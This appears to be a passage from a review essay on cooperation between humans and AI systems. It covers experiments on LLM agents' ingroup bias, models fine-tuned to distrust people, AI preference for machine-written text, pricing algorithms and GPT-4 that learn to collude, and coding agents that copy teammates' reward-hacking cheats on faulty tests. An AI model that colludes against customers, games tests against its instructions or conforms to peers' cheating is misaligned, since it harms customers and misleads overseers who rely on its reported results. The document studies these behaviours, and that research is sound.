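People do not always cooperate less with machines. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a 2026 review, concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen human cooperation, and cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they believed were machines. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), players saw only anonymous group totals, and their cooperation followed how the group behaved, regardless of whether a partner was labeled human or AI.

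People also adjust to what they believe a machine can do. In Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, people played a number-guessing game in which perfect reasoners would all choose zero. They chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, and those who chose zero mentioned the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their willingness to cooperate. These beliefs will change as models do, so the percentages above are unlikely to hold for long. None of the experiments gave the machine the advantages in speed or force that an advanced AI system might have over a person.

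### When the model knows that its partner is a person

The opposite test is to tell the model who it is facing. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a classic method from social psychology, splitting 64 language model agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing from thirteen options, which ranged from favouring one recipient to favouring the other. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents favoured the one from their own. When the researchers told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans, the favouritism vanished and the agents chose options near the middle.

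That is encouraging, because it is close to the opposite of what Hendrycks fears. But the favouritism could return when agents were unsure whether the other party was really human, and people who deal with agents through forms, messages or other agents may often look like another program. The task also had no repeated meetings and no stake for the agent, so it measures fairness between third parties, not reciprocity.

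Other experiments also find that models play differently when the description of the partner changes. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) tested 28 models in the same kind of guessing game, and 21 of them changed their guesses depending on whether they were told their opponents were humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. They guessed lower against AI than against people, and lowest against models like themselves. The paper calls this self-awareness, but that term is too strong, because a model could produce the pattern by repeating the common view that computers reason better than people. The guesses also don't measure goodwill.

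Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models contribute points to a shared pot over 20 rounds. They told some models that the partner was "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that it was the same model. Models told to value the common good contributed 0.4 to 2.8 fewer points out of ten when they thought they were facing themselves, while models told to be selfish contributed 2 to 3.3 more. When the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them each round, these differences shrank to well under a point and varied in direction. The study had no condition involving humans. The result is a reason not to read much into any single wording, including the one that made Wang's agents fair to people.

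A model's training data about people may matter more than a label. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles about how people use AI assistants, with more than 12,000 articles per copy. In one set of articles, users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit others. The copies then played a version of the Trust game, in which they could send part of $10 to a partner, who received triple the amount and might return some.

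After a record of ten generous exchanges, the copy trained on exploitative users sent $7.30 to "a person" but only $3.70 to someone identified as a user of AI assistants. The copy trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 to either. After a record of ten exploitative exchanges, the distrustful copy sent 8 cents to a person but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. The money was no safer with the device, so the gap reflected distrust of people. In a separate simulation of a shared resource, adding one distrustful agent to four ordinary ones led all 15 groups to exhaust the resource within twelve months. When the added agent was trained on helpful users, 14 of the 15 groups lasted.

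These copies are artificial, and some details did not repeat in a second model. But journalists and AI companies publish accounts of how people misuse AI, and later models train on such text. Beliefs shifted even when the unflattering articles made up only 1 per cent of the training material. A future model's conduct towards people may therefore depend as much on what its developers allow into its training data as on any calculation of what people can do in return.

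### A preference for machine-written text

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had language models choose between items such as products and research papers based on short descriptions, some written by people and some by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly picked the item with the machine-written description, and did so more consistently than human judges. The researchers warn that markets where AI systems make many of the choices could disadvantage people in general.

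A model's preference for model-written product descriptions is weak evidence that machines are beginning to cooperate against people. A product description cannot repay a favour or punish a slight, so the choice involves no partner, payoff or second meeting. The model may simply prefer the style it was trained to produce. If models were favouring their own kin, each should also prefer its own text to that of other models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found no detectable preference of this kind.

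However, the harm to people does not depend on loyalty. If an AI system screens job applications and prefers machine-written ones, applicants who write their own are at a disadvantage even though no machine gains anything. The style of machine writing could also work as a crude tag. The handshakes in the Moran simulations began as accidental patterns that selection then made useful, and the same could happen to a widespread house style. No experiment has looked for this yet, and better models may write in a style that neither people nor machines can recognize.

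### Programs that learned to keep prices high

When two competing firms set prices, they play a game in which their customers have no move. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello had learning programs play this game. In their basic market, each item costs 1 to make. Ordinary competition between the two firms leads to a price of about 1.47, while a single owner of both would charge about 1.92. If the firms could choose only between these two prices, each would earn the following profit per round, according to the formulas for that market.

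| A firm that charges... | ...when its rival charges 1.92 | ...when its rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which charging the high price counts as cooperating. Reciprocity can sustain the high price if the weight of the next round is at least 0.21, and the economists set that weight at 0.95. When both firms move from the low price to the high one, together they gain 0.23 a round and their customers lose 0.39.

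The programs could choose from fifteen prices and had data only on the previous round's prices. Each kept an estimate of the long-run profit from every price in every situation, and improved the estimates by trial and error. The programs could not send each other messages and were not instructed to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they settled on prices that typically earned them between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought.

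High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In the next round the other program cut its price too. Both kept their prices down briefly, then raised them gradually to roughly the old level after five to seven rounds. The original cut was unprofitable. The programs had found a strategy that was retaliatory and forgiving, the words Axelrod used for tit-for-tat. Its punishment lasted several rounds, which makes it more like the strategies that did best in Lindgren's simulation.

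Independent learners usually end up defecting, but these programs gave weight to past experience and future rewards, and they practised against the same partner for a very long time. A real shop could not charge bad prices for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Customers also benefit when more firms compete. The share of the extra profit fell from about 85 per cent with two firms to 64 with three and 56 with four.

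Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied a real market, German petrol stations, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). The stations have to report every price change to a public agency, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. The researchers could not see which stations bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and by different amounts, and to react faster to rivals.

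Stations that adopted the software raised their average margins by 9 per cent, but only if they had competitors nearby. In local markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28 per cent if both did, starting about a year after the second station switched. A better forecast of demand would have helped a lone adopter too, so this pattern suggests that margins rose because of how the programs responded to each other. The delay is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. However, the study relied on inferences about which stations used the software, and it cannot show what the software was doing internally. It also did not include an experiment in which one station was made to cut its price to see whether the other would punish it.

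Language models can reach high prices without long training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market, with access to past prices and a place to keep notes. The instructions asked for long-run profit and mentioned neither collusion nor cooperation. The copies reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Here too, the wording mattered. Prices were lower when the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and the notes suggest that models given the other wording avoided undercutting so as not to start a price war.

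These studies are worrying for more capable agents, since faster learning and longer planning both make this kind of reciprocity easier. They do not show how common it will be, because real markets have more sellers, new entrants, and customers who use their own programs to compare prices. Competition law is a limited check, because in most countries it forbids agreements between firms, and programs that only respond to each other's prices have not made an agreement.

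### Cheating that spreads between agents

The pricing programs responded to each other's moves. In experiments on teams of coding agents, machines with no game between them took up the same behaviour against the interest of whoever had set the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

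Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted each one.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| Only the task, plus a sentence saying that work passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
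| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

(The rows come from several experiments, all with the same model, so small differences between them mean little.)

This is conformity rather than reciprocity, because a teammate's cheat neither helped nor hurt the agent that saw it, so copying it repaid nobody. Vaid offers two explanations. The accepted label may have worked as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed the result so much. Agents could also learn a method from the record, where every honest solution had failed and the cheat had passed, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat. Both explanations are probably right, so withdrawing the permission would not be enough without also removing the cheat from view.

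Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no work was labelled. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Cheating seems to last about as long as the record of it. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent.

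Hendrycks hoped that coalitions of AI systems might help to police others, and these experiments include a small-scale example. Some honest agents warned their teammates that the test was faulty and reminded them of the rule. After such a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82 per cent when the system had already accepted the cheat.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gives another reason to think that AI agents may be less likely to heed a warning from a person. Language models conformed to a majority in 13.3 per cent of cases when they knew nothing about its members, and in 17.4 per cent when the majority were fellow AI systems rather than humans. The effect is small, much smaller than the equivalent among people, and the study did not test warnings from humans.

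Capable agents differ in whether they copy cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one, while every OpenAI model in the experiments was more likely to cheat after seeing one. With one accepted cheat in the record, the older gpt-4.1 cheated 86 per cent of the time, gpt-5.6-luna 96 per cent and gpt-5.6-terra 58 per cent. Training is the most likely cause of the differences, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and other researchers found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Every task was also a short programming problem that no honest agent could pass, unlike most work that people give to agents.
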